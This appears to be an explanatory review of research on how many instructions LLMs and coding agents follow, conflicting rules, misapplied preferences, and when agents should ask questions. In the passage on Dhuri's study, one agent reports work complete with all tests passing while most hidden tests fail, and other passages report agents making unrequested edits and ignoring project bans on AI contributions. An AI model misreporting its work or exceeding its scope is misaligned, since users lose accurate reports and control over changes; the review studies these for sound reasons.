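*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz et al., 2025) tested 20 models by having them write a business report containing up to 500 specified words, with each word counting as one instruction. According to Kutomanov's summary, the best model included 68% of the words when given 500. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost perfect up to a certain number of instructions and then deteriorated quickly, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined steadily. When models failed to follow some of many instructions, they mostly left the words out.

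*Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* (2026) rescored the same reports for 24 configurations of these models. Compliance ranged from 92% to 100% with 10 instructions and from about 7% to 69% with 500. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. The results with 10 instructions are probably closer to everyday use, since few people give an assistant 500 requirements for one document.

*Instruction Stacking Collapse* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) tested somewhat newer models with more varied instructions, such as producing valid JSON (a structured data format), staying under 50 words or mentioning a year. It combined 1 to 20 of these at random and used a program to check whether the model followed each one. The table shows the share of instructions that each model followed when giving advice.

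| Instructions | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| 5 | 83% | 82% | 85% |
| 20 | 60% | 43% | 20% |

Some combinations of instructions were impossible to follow, such as writing at most 50 words and at least 150, so the decline overstates how much the models forgot. The ranking also depends on the task. When writing code under 20 instructions, GPT-5-mini followed 44% of them, almost as many as Sonnet.

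A model can follow a large share of its instructions even when hardly any of its responses follow them all. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) tested 15 models with up to 12 constraints. With seven constraints, even the strongest model met all of them in fewer than half of cases, and 12 of the 15 models fell below half with three or fewer. Eliav's *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) used between 10 and 160 rules. Kutomanov reports that by 80 rules, almost every response from each of five models broke at least one rule, regardless of the rules' format or position.

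A long rules file isn't necessarily a problem, however. McMillan lengthened the file from 25 lines to 500 and found no detectable effect on compliance with the comment rule, which stayed between 60% and 68%. Moving the rule within a 250-line file made no detectable difference either. A likely explanation is that most of the added lines didn't compete with the comment rule. In the other experiments, every instruction applied to the same response. The number of rules that apply to a single request may therefore matter more than the length of the file.

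### How small failure rates add up

Suppose 20 rules apply to a request and the agent follows each one 95% of the time. If following one rule doesn't affect the chance of following another, the agent will follow all 20 about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). At 99% per rule, it will follow all 20 about 82% of the time.

| Rules that apply | All followed, at 95% each | All followed, at 99% each |
|---|---|---|
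| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% |

The agent would need to follow each of the 20 rules about 99.5% of the time to follow them all in 90% of cases. If it follows each rule 95% of the time, it breaks one rule per request on average. A single broken rule is therefore expected from a fairly reliable model and doesn't show that the file failed to load.

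Instructions are only approximately independent, partly because some interfere with each other. Anand and Chattaraj tested all 231 pairs of their instructions and found 15 that no response could satisfy together. In about 12% of the remaining pairs, the model followed both instructions significantly less often than its separate rates predicted, although this figure depends on the statistical test. For example, the model never produced exactly five bullet points together with a section of assumptions, even though a response can contain both. For some other pairs, it followed both instructions more often than expected. The 15-model study found only weak interactions among its constraints, so the size of the effect seems to depend on the instructions.

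Failures can also share a cause. If Claude Code loads the file in 95% of sessions and the agent then follows every rule, each rule has a 95% success rate, and the agent follows all 20 in 95% of sessions, not the 36% expected if failures were independent. If failures never coincide, and each of the 20 rules fails 5% of the time, the agent breaks exactly one rule in every session. A 95% success rate per rule is therefore consistent with the agent following all 20 rules in anywhere from 0% to 95% of sessions.

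Rules rarely have equal success rates. If an agent always follows 19 rules and never follows the twentieth, its average is 95%, but it never follows all 20. The large split in *Do They Do as They Are Told?* suggests that many real files contain rules like the twentieth. Finding and rewriting such a rule would help much more than making the whole file slightly more persuasive.

The calculation also requires the right starting rate. A model that follows a rule 95% of the time when given only that rule may follow it less often when given 19 others as well, as in the experiment by Anand and Chattaraj.

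### When another instruction conflicts

McMillan also tested a direct contradiction, in which CLAUDE.md required a comment inside each function and AGENTS.md allowed documentation above the function but prohibited comments inside it. Compliance with the CLAUDE.md rule was 64.1% with the contradiction and 63.7% without it. The agent may have treated the specific comment as an exception to a general style rule. The test used only one pair of instructions, so it doesn't show that contradictions are generally harmless.

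A rule is harder to follow when it conflicts with the user's request. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) tested agents on 106 tasks from 49 open-source projects with written rules about AI contributions. Some projects required contributors to disclose AI assistance or run certain checks. Others banned AI contributions or reserved a step for a human. A program checked simple facts, such as whether a test had run, and a model judged the rest using instructions written by people.

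The four agents were Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, OpenCode with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.5. Without help, none ever refused a banned contribution or handed over a reserved step. The main reason may be that they seldom saw the rules, since they opened the policy file in only 3.5% of runs where it didn't load automatically.

The researchers then copied the relevant rule into AGENTS.md, which every agent received at the start. Disclosure rose from 37% to 77% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 40% to 76% for GPT-5.5. But three agents still never refused banned work, and GPT-5.5 refused in only 3 of 30 runs. When the researchers let an agent finish and then told it which clause it had broken, Sonnet 4.6 withdrew its contribution in 7 of 30 runs and GPT-5.5 in none.

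An agent can disclose its assistance and still complete the task, but it can't complete a task it refuses. It may also rank the user's request above a project's policy, so users might not welcome these refusals. A rule to ask first only delays the task, so agents may follow it more readily than a ban. The closest comparison is handing a step over to a human, which the researchers tested in only 9 or 10 usable runs per agent. Even after feedback, only DeepSeek's model complied, in 3 of 9 runs.

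Two rules in one file can also conflict. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave four agents a 278-word rules file that told them to do exactly what the task asked, but also to add idempotency keys (labels that stop a system from processing the same request twice). The tasks didn't call for these keys, and Dhuri hadn't intended the conflict.

Claude Code with Opus 5.5, Gemini CLI and an agent using a DeepSeek model followed the task, and their scores on hidden tests changed by less than 2.5 points. Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol added the keys, and its score fell from 99.0% without the file to 67.7% with it. In 11 of 36 steps, it reported that the task was complete and all tests passed, but fewer than half of the hidden tests passed. Its own tests had passed, so a user reading the report would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

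Those 11 steps came from only four small projects, and the hidden tests reflect Dhuri's view of which rule should win. But the result shows that a model can do worse by following a rule than by ignoring it. Given OpenAI's warning about GPT-6 Astra's sensitivity to such files, this risk may persist as models get better at following instructions.

### Following a preference where it doesn't belong

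Suppose the tenant with the broken boiler has told ChatGPT to use jokes and emoji. The tenant probably doesn't want them in an email asking the landlord for a rent reduction, but a test that rewards following every preference would count a joke in that email as a success.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue in *BenchPreS* that earlier benchmarks don't show whether a model leaves out a preference when it should. One of these is PrefEval, from Zhao and colleagues' *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (2025), which tests whether models infer, retain and apply a user's preferences over long conversations.

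Yoon and colleagues gave 10 models the stored profiles of 10 simulated users and had the models write formal messages in 39 situations, such as explaining rental history to a screening company. Each profile contained five preferences about things like tone, emoji and nicknames. People decided in advance which preferences suited each message, and a judge model checked which ones appeared in it. The researchers then repeated the test for four models with an added instruction to apply only the preferences that suited the task.

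| Model | Unsuitable preferences applied | With the added instruction | Suitable preferences applied | With the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86% | 13% | 89% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61% | 41% | 88% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 14% | 88% | 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41% | 22% | 87% | 87% |

All 10 models could recall the preferences when asked, so forgetting doesn't explain the errors. Turning on reasoning in two model families made the models apply more of both the suitable and the unsuitable preferences. The added instruction worked much better, and the models still applied almost as many suitable preferences. Vendors have since released newer models, but anyone with playful custom instructions can still add "Ignore these preferences in anything I send to other people."

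The researchers chose only cases where people would readily agree on what was suitable. Rules about when to ask questions are often less clear, because programmers differ on which questions are a nuisance.

### What the evidence covers

Nearly all of these compliance figures concern form. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* shows how instructions about latitude get left out of such research. The study extracted 14,902 possible instructions but could measure compliance with only 2,053, or about 14%. "Run the linter" was a typical problem, because the finished files don't show whether the agent ran the tool. For the same reason, a study that looks only at finished code can't measure whether an agent followed a rule about asking questions.

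The refusals and handovers that Yang and colleagues studied concern latitude, as does the conflict in Dhuri's file. Experiments on the scope of a task, such as those by Zhu and colleagues and Eun and colleagues, also concern latitude. No published experiment appears to have measured how well a current model follows "Ask only when it matters" as a standing instruction.

Using another model as the judge makes such an experiment easier but less trustworthy. Kutomanov cites a study by Harada and colleagues in which models had to follow ten instructions at once. A judge model marked 65.7% of responses as following all ten, while a program marked only 21.3%. If judge models inflate scores this much on rules with definite answers, people need to check their verdicts on whether a question was necessary.

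McMillan found by accident that Opus 4.7 asked clarifying questions less often when it had a rules file. In a mode where nobody could answer, it asked a question instead of writing code in 18 of 100 runs (18%) with a rules file, compared with 20 of 50 (40%) without one. The files may have contained answers to some of the questions the model would have asked. If so, giving a model facts about a project can reduce its questions without any instruction to ask less.

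Research on unrequested actions addresses latitude more directly, but it often doesn't test a standing instruction. Qu and colleagues found that the product a model runs in affects out-of-scope actions as much as the model does. With Sonnet 4.6, these actions occurred in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code, 10.4% in Gemini CLI, 5.4% in Codex and 1.1% in OpenHands, an agent that asks before it continues. An instruction that works in one product may therefore be unnecessary or too weak in another.

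Their full results also suggest that stating limits may help less than their first comparison implied. The effect of removing the statement of consent, measured with the model GLM-4.6, shrank from 17.1 points to 2.6 when the researchers also varied the wording, files and other details.

*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) has the best figures for current models. It examines 7,660 successful solutions by 18 models, including GPT-6 Astra, in GitHub Copilot's command-line agent. On a standard set of Python tasks, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the original developer. Tests made up 61% of the extra edits and documentation another 13%, which many users would welcome.

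To find unnecessary code, the researchers removed each block of changed code separately and reran the task's tests. On average, 11% of an agent's blocks could be removed this way without failing the tests, compared with about 14% of a developer's. By this measure, agents wrote slightly less unnecessary code than developers, but a stricter check that also compared the code's behavior reversed the result. The tests can also pass without a block that the user needs. Still, 89% of the agents' unneeded blocks changed what the program did, so a reviewer shouldn't assume they are harmless.

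*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* found higher rates in some settings, with unintended changes inside a function in up to 59.3% of coding cases.

It is unclear how much a scope rule would reduce such changes in a large project. Asking models to preserve the original code worked on the short functions that Zhu and colleagues tested, but Goel and colleagues cite a study by Luo and colleagues in which similar requests barely helped in whole repositories.

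### A test for one's own setting

A user can learn more about a particular instruction by trying it on ten ambiguous requests, with the setting on and then off. The requests should include some where a wrong guess would matter and some where it wouldn't. For a programmer testing a rule about when to ask, they might be:

| A question is worth asking | A sensible guess is enough |
|---|---|
| "Fix the login test" (nothing shows whether the rename was deliberate) | "Shorten this error message" |
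| "Delete the old accounts" | "Sort the user list" |
| "Make the export match the report" | "Give this function a clearer name" |
| "Merge the two address fields" | "Add a heading to the settings page" |
| "Apply the new prices" | "Add a test for the date format" |

The test takes four steps:

1. Make a copy of the project with no access to real accounts or services. For each request, write down what the finished job should include and a short answer to the question the agent is most likely to ask.
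2. Run each request in a new session with the setting on, then restore the files and run it with the setting off. Keep the model, effort level and permission mode the same.
3. If the agent asks a question, give the prepared answer and let it finish.
4. For each run, count the questions, the changes that the request neither asked for nor needed, and the parts of the job left unfinished.

People tend to see the improvement they hoped for, so it helps to have somebody else shuffle the results and hide which setting produced them. The user should also count questions separately for the two columns. An agent that asks five questions is following "Ask only when it matters" if they are about the requests on the left, but not if they are about the requests on the right.

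A stricter setting can leave work unfinished, such as tests that the agent broke with its own edits and then didn't fix because of a scope rule.

A model's responses vary from run to run, so small differences between the settings are weak evidence. Suppose the model asks a different number of questions under the two settings for three of the ten requests, and all three differences are in the same direction. If the setting had no effect, three differences would all be in the same direction a quarter of the time (2 × 0.5³). Six would all be in the same direction only about 3% of the time. If the result is in between, the user can repeat the ten requests.

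A standing instruction is easiest to follow in a new session, so the user should also try two of the requests from the left column at the end of a long working session. If the agent has stopped asking by then, the user can repeat the instruction in any request where a wrong guess would cause serious problems.

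## Explicit settings compared with inference from context

An assistant whose settings are off still infers what the user wants from the request, the project's files and perhaps a memory of earlier conversations. An explicit setting is useful only where it works better than that inference or adds to it.

### Stable wishes and present meaning

A setting can record a preference that changes little between requests, such as how much the user minds interruptions. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) lists several such preferences, including no questions, one question at a time, and questions only at the beginning. A user can state any of these in a sentence, while an assistant might need many conversations to learn it by observation.

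A setting cannot record what a programmer means by a particular request, such as "Fix the login test." The assistant has to infer that from the wording, the code, the version history and perhaps how the programmer handled similar requests before. The survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction between behavioral preferences, such as tone, which are often stable across tasks, and topical preferences, which concern what matters in a given context. Preferences about initiative have elements of both. For example, a programmer may dislike questions in general but want one before the assistant edits the payment code.

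Whether a request is ambiguous also depends on who made it, since something ambiguous to one user may be clear to another (*Let Me Clarify*, 2026). The programmer who renamed the login field this morning may not realize that the agent can't tell whether the change was deliberate.

### The threshold for asking

The standard way to combine these two kinds of information comes from *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, Microsoft Research, 1999). The paper describes LookOut, a program that read each email the user opened and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. LookOut then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, depending on the estimate. Horvitz gave each outcome a value, such as the value of acting when the user didn't want help, and had the program choose the option with the highest expected value.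 This produces two probability thresholds, one between doing nothing and asking, and one between asking and acting.

Doing nothing is rarely an option for an agent that has just received a request, so the second threshold matters more here. It has a simple form if a correct action costs nothing and an answer removes all doubt. Suppose the agent's guess is right with probability *p*, a wrong action costs *W* and a question costs *Q*. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*W*, and asking costs *Q*. The agent should therefore act when

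(1 − *p*)*W* < *Q*, or equivalently *p* > 1 − *Q*/*W*.

With the cost of a question set to 1, the threshold rises quickly with the cost of a mistake:

| Cost of a wrong action | Act if the guess is more likely right than |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.99 |

An agent that is 95% sure about the rename should act without asking if the programmer will spot a wrong edit to the login test at once, because the mistake might be only twice as bad as the interruption of a question. It should ask first if a wrong edit would hide a real bug until after the release, because that might be 100 times as bad.

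The threshold also changes with the user's circumstances. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, and that failing to act does more harm when the user is in a hurry. If a programmer with a release in an hour finds a question five times as disruptive as usual, the threshold for *W* = 10 drops from 0.9 to 0.5.

LookOut let users enter these values, or set the two thresholds directly, while the program estimated the probability from the email. The same division suits AI assistants, because the text of a request can help a model judge what the user means but seldom shows how much the user would mind being asked a question or getting a mistake.

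### A hundred requests

Suppose a user makes 100 requests, of which 80 are clear and 20 are ambiguous, with *Q* = 1 and *W* = 10. The assistant's best guess is right for 98% of the clear requests and 60% of the ambiguous ones.

- Always asking costs 100 × 1 = **100**.
- Never asking costs 80 × 0.02 × 10 for the clear requests and 20 × 0.4 × 10 for the ambiguous ones, or 16 + 80 = **96**.
- Asking only about the ambiguous requests costs 16 + 20 = **36**.

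The two blanket rules cost almost the same, and selective asking costs less than 40% as much as either. But this assumes that the assistant can identify the ambiguous requests perfectly. Suppose it spots only a share *d* of them and needlessly asks about a share *f* of the clear ones. Each ambiguous request it spots replaces an expected cost of 4 with a question costing 1, which saves 3. Each needless question replaces an expected cost of 0.2 with 1, which adds 0.8. The total cost is then

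96 − 60*d* + 64*f*.

An assistant that spots 70% of the ambiguous requests and asks needless questions about 10% of the clear ones has a penalty of about 60, still well below the penalty for either blanket rule.

### When inference loses its advantage

Selective asking helps only if the assistant can tell which requests are ambiguous. In the example, it is better than never asking only when *f* is below about 94% of *d*. An assistant that asks at random has equal *d* and *f*, so it does slightly worse than one that never asks.

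It also stops helping when mistakes are very minor or very serious. The table repeats the calculation for wrong actions at three levels of severity, and the last column assumes perfect detection of ambiguous requests.

| Cost of a wrong action | Never ask | Always ask | Ask only about ambiguous requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | **19.2** | 100 | 23.2 |
| 10 | 96 | 100 | **36** |
| 100 | 960 | **100** | 180 |

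If a mistake is only twice as bad as a question, the assistant can act on a guess that is right 60% of the time. If a mistake is 100 times as bad, the assistant has to ask even about clear requests, because a 98% chance of being right is below the 99% threshold. With these probabilities, asking about just the unclear requests works best only if a mistake is between 2.5 and 50 times as bad as a question. Outside that range, a blanket rule to always ask or never ask works better, and the user can state it directly.

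### User-set and self-adjusting menus

Designers argued over whether users should adjust an interface themselves or the software should do it for them long before chat assistants existed. The menus in Microsoft Office 2000 hid items that the user seldom chose. Users could turn this feature off, and they could reset the usage data behind it but not view or edit that data.

*A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus* (Findlater and McGrenere, 2004) tested three kinds of menu on 27 students. Each menu had room for four items at the top for quick access. In the fixed menu, these were the four items the task used most, which a designer would rarely know in advance. Participants chose the items in the user-set menu, while software chose them in the self-adjusting menu from recent and frequent selections. Participants made the same 200 selections twice with each menu and could customize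 the user-set one only between the two rounds.

| Menu | Average time in round two, all 27 | Average time, the 22 who customized for the task | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 307 seconds | 302 seconds | 4 |
| User-set | 319 seconds | 301 seconds | 15 |
| Self-adjusting | 332 seconds | 327 seconds | 8 |

People who customized the menu properly did as well with it as with the ideal fixed menu. Four of the five who didn't customize properly had started with the user-set menu, before seeing how much the top positions could help. Evidently, making the control easy to use was not enough without an example of its benefits.

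Customizing took 142 seconds on average and saved about 26 seconds per 200 selections compared with the self-adjusting menu. The researchers based the task on the records of an office assistant who took about four weeks to make that many selections. At that rate, a user would need around five months to recover the time spent customizing.

The result may not carry over fully to AI assistants, because a self-adjusting menu moves items that people have learned to find, while an assistant's inference doesn't rearrange anything. However, six participants complained that the self-adjusting menu was inconsistent, and an agent that asks about one rename but not the next could draw the same complaint. The menu evidence is also mixed. Findlater and McGrenere cite a 1985 experiment by Greenberg and Witten in which a self-adjusting telephone directory was faster than a fixed one.

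The effort of customizing software is an old problem. Mackay (1991), in *Triggers and Barriers to Customizing Software*, studied 51 staff members at MIT over four months. Lack of time was the most common obstacle (63%), followed by software that was too hard to modify (33%). People often customized because they noticed they were repeating something (43%), wanted to restore old behavior after the system changed (43%) or had become too annoyed to continue (41%).

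Mackay also found that people were most likely to customize when they first learned the software, which is when they knew least about what they needed. Writing "Ask before editing a test" is easier than configuring a Unix workstation was in 1991, but new users still can't predict which of an agent's behaviors will annoy them. Inference from context gives some help to people who write their settings too early or never write any.

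### Stated and inferred preferences in AI assistants

No published experiment appears to have compared letting users set how literal or proactive an assistant should be with having the assistant infer this from context. The closest experiments either concern other preferences or include only one of the two methods.

In *Steerable Chatbots* (2025), Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues had 14 people use four chatbots for tasks such as choosing gifts and restaurants. Participants first rated their preferences, for instance between budget and luxury. The researchers then measured how closely the chatbots' suggestions matched these ratings, using a correlation in which 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

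| How the chatbot got the preference | Correlation with the participant's rating | Favorite of |
|---|---|---|
| The user typed it in the conversation | 0.11 (not significant) | 0 |
| The user set a slider | 0.46 | 6 |
| The user chose between pairs of sample answers before starting | 0.59 | 3 |
| The chatbot inferred it from the user's messages | 0.26 (not significant) | 5 |

The slider matched people's preferences better than inference did. But the experiment used a small model, Gemma 2 9B, and a simple learning method that the researchers describe as a proof of concept. The figure for sample answers is also hard to interpret, because the setting those answers produced had almost no relationship to what the chatbot then suggested (0.04). Some of the match may have come from people correcting the chatbot in conversation. One participant's choices wrongly produced a strong budget setting,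 and they had to keep asking for things like "designer options".

None of the three alternatives scored significantly higher than plain typing for satisfaction or perceived control. Participants had different favorites, though. Some wanted to control the personalization themselves, while others preferred to talk and let the chatbot adjust.

Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique (2026), in *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, found a small advantage for inference. They generated 9,000 hotel and restaurant conversations in which a model played a user with a personality trait. They either told the assistant nothing about the trait, told it to adapt to the user's behavior, or gave it the trait's name and description. Model judges preferred both kinds of adaptation to none, and preferred adapting to behavior over using the label by 52% to 43%. With users labeled "disagreeable",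 two of the three assistants became hostile in return.

A personality label is a poor substitute for a setting, though, because it describes the user and leaves the model to infer how to respond. "I'm impatient" has the same weakness, while "Ask me at most one question" specifies the behavior. The experiment is therefore better evidence against describing oneself in custom instructions than against stating what one wants. Both kinds of adaptation also made the assistant less truthful.

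*PrefIx* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested preferences closer to latitude, such as how often the agent should seek confirmation. Four models worked with simulated users and received either generic instructions or a sample of past interactions from which to infer the user's preferences. The past interactions raised the average score for matching those preferences from 3.28 to 3.88 on a five-point scale. Preferences about strategy and initiative improved less than preferences about transparency. No simulated user stated a preference outright, so the experiment shows only that inference works better than having no information about the user.

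Wrong inferences also cause problems. In *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026), people performed worse and reported more effort when an assistant adapted its proactive help to them wrongly or at random than when it adapted correctly.

### Inferring from history or asking

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can tell what to infer and what to ask the user. If a user says "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", past reservations can identify the restaurant, but only the user can supply the time and the number of guests. The benchmark has 130 such tasks on a simulated iPhone, with a history of 3,051 events from one invented user. A model plays this user and answers the agent's questions.

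Claude Opus 5, the best of seven models, completed 91.6% of the required actions but got every detail right in 47.7% of tasks. No model asked for more than about 44% of the details that only the user could supply. The researchers chose many of these details to differ from the app's pre-filled values, so guessing probably fails more often in these tasks than in ordinary use.

When Qwen 3.8-27B received the 50 most relevant events from the user's history, its score on details it could infer rose from 35% to 63%, and the full history didn't raise it further. But as it received more history, its rate of asking for details the history couldn't supply fell from 33.6% to 21.2%. Having more history can apparently make an assistant too confident about details it doesn't know.

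The researchers then had two models look for unresolved details and ask about them before starting work.

| | Sonnet 5 | With the added step | Qwen 3.8-27B | With the added step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with every detail right | 39.2% | 53.8% | 26.2% | 35.4% |
| Necessary details the model asked for | 25.7% | 85.0% | 21.2% | 69.0% |
| Share of its questions that were necessary | 60.4% | 42.5% | 70.6% | 60.9% |

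We can use these rates to roughly estimate the benefit of better asking in the 100-request example if we treat each necessary detail as an ambiguous request and assume that each unnecessary question concerns a clear one. Sonnet 5's normal behavior then has *d* = 0.26 and *f* = 0.04, for a total penalty of about 83. The added step raises *d* to 0.85 and *f* to 0.29, and lowers the penalty to about 63. The extra questions are worthwhile at *W* = 10, but the normal behavior would be better if a mistake counted less than about six times as much as a question.

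Users can change how often agents ask questions by stating what they want. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), agents working on action tasks asked questions in 78% of cases where the simulated user wanted to review first, compared with 16% where the user told them to act. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing a latitude setting, although the user's wish was part of the request and agents were mostly just asking for confirmation.

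Many of the agents' questions clarified little. Of the 609 they asked across the benchmark, 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, 53% were about one the user had already stated, and 23% were unrelated to any requirement.

Asking is less worthwhile when the questions are poor. If a question resolves the ambiguity with probability *r*, the expected loss from asking is *Q* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *p*)*W*. With *r* = 0.24, the expected loss for an ambiguous request from the example is 1 + 0.76 × 4 = 4.04 if the assistant asks and 4 if it just acts. The value of *r* is uncertain, since confirming a stated requirement can still prevent a mistake. But an instruction to ask more often is much less useful if the model asks about the wrong things.

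### Learned memory

Memory lets an assistant keep an inference and reuse it later. OpenAI recommends custom instructions for stable preferences such as tone and format, the prompt for the task at hand, and memory for recurring context such as a user's common projects. It advises against saving one-off details.

ChatGPT's memory can contain both settings and inferences. A programmer can create a setting by typing "Remember that I want to approve changes to tests". ChatGPT might also infer from a month of quick approvals that the programmer doesn't care about test changes, and this inference may influence later conversations in the same way. The inference can become outdated, as a setting can, and the programmer may not know it exists. They can ask "What do you remember about me?" and tell ChatGPT to forget the item, but they have to suspect a problem first.

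A memory can also be accurate but irrelevant to the current task. A programmer may let an agent edit tests freely in a hobby project but want to check every change at work. *CUPID* (2025) tests preferences that differ by context and reports improvements of 20 to 30 points when models receive the past sessions that match the current one.

According to *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), data from many users can show which preferences commonly vary, but can't fully determine what a particular person wants. For example, an assistant might learn from thousands of programmers that they disagree about test edits and still not know what its current user prefers.

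### Outdated settings and unseen guesses

The main argument for settings is that users can see and correct them. *The New Social Image* (2026) notes that people are more likely to understand a system's proactive behavior when it follows from preferences they have stated. Several people Bo and colleagues interviewed wanted to edit what a chatbot had learned about them, and one felt judged by the idea that the chatbot might attribute to them a preference they didn't have.

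A visible setting helps only if somebody looks at it. Suppose a programmer new to a project adds "Ask before editing any test" to the assistant's settings file. A year later, they know the tests well and approve every edit, but the rule remains because approving takes less effort than finding the file. Their approvals would be good evidence that the rule is out of date, but an assistant that only follows the rule ignores them.

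Inference can also rely too heavily on past behavior, though it should do better here than explicit settings. Ning and colleagues included tasks in which the user's recent behavior differed from an older pattern, such as choosing aisle seats after years of window seats, and tasks in which the request contradicted the user's habits. Models matched the user's wishes less well on both kinds of task than on the benchmark as a whole.

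The more serious problem occurs when the agent doesn't recognize that it is making a choice. One agent in the experiment had to book a round trip without being told the dates. It accepted the dates the app had already filled in, without considering that the user might have others in mind. Neither a cost threshold nor the instruction "Ask if you're unsure" would have prevented this, because the agent wasn't unsure.

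Agents asked roughly 2.3 times as many questions when the user's preferred option was unavailable. On the login test, an agent may therefore be more likely to ask a question when a file is missing than when the rename has two reasonable interpretations.

### Combined designs

In some designs, the user sets a limit and the assistant uses its judgment within it. OpenAI's sample prompt for GPT-6 has the model infer the scope of a task but make an exception for destructive or irreversible steps. The calculation for mistakes of different severity supports this arrangement. When a mistake is serious enough, a blanket rule to ask works better than even perfect detection of ambiguity, while inference is most useful for mistakes of moderate severity. Such a limit is also easy to turn into a permission rule.

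The weakness of this limit is that it allows mistakes that look harmless. Editing the login test is reversible, so the agent may go ahead even if the rename was a mistake. The user can set a stricter limit for tests that cover something important, but has to know in advance which tests those are.

An assistant can also infer a setting and ask the user to confirm it. Suppose the programmer has twice undone an agent's changes to related tests. The agent could suggest adding "Repair only the test I name" to the rules file. The programmer then doesn't have to write the rule, and everyone on the project can see it.

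This idea is older than AI assistants. Findlater and McGrenere proposed having software suggest which items to add to a user's menu. In *What role can adaptive support play in an adaptable system?*, Bunt, Conati and McGrenere (2004) simulated people customizing an interface. Some strategies were more efficient than others, which the researchers saw as a reason for the system to offer suggestions. Mackay found that people often customized after noticing that they were repeating the same actions. Software can detect repetition too, so this may be a good time for it to make a suggestion.

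People may approve suggested rules as readily as they approve permission prompts, but a carelessly approved rule affects every later request, not just one file as an edit would. Suggestions that restrict the agent are therefore safer than those that give it more freedom. Any suggestion that gives the agent more freedom should state what it would stop asking about.

An assistant shouldn't loosen a limit without confirmation. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) warns against treating a predicted preference as consent to collect, retain or disclose personal information. The same reasoning applies to actions. A programmer who has approved 50 test edits has given good evidence that they would approve the next one, but hasn't agreed to let the agent delete a test.

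Confirmed rules also need maintenance as they accumulate. *Semantic Commit* (2025) describes a tool that finds conflicts when users update the instructions an AI has stored. Users could resolve conflicts one at a time or apply all changes at once, and the paper recommends that agents offer both. Reviewing each conflict makes sense for a rule about production data, but would be tedious for 20 notes about formatting.

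A third design follows LookOut more closely, with the user stating the costs and the assistant estimating the probabilities. Current assistants have no fields for *Q* and *W*, but a user can describe them in plain language:

> Before you start, list the choices my request leaves open. Ask me about a choice only if a wrong guess would take me more than ten minutes to fix. For the others, make a sensible guess and tell me what it was.

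The first sentence uses the step that made Sonnet 5 ask for far more of the details it needed. The second is meant to limit the needless questions that came with that step. Nobody seems to have tested this combination, and its success depends on how well the model can estimate how much harm a mistake would do. On the login test, the agent would have to infer that a wrong guess about the rename could leave a broken form in the release.
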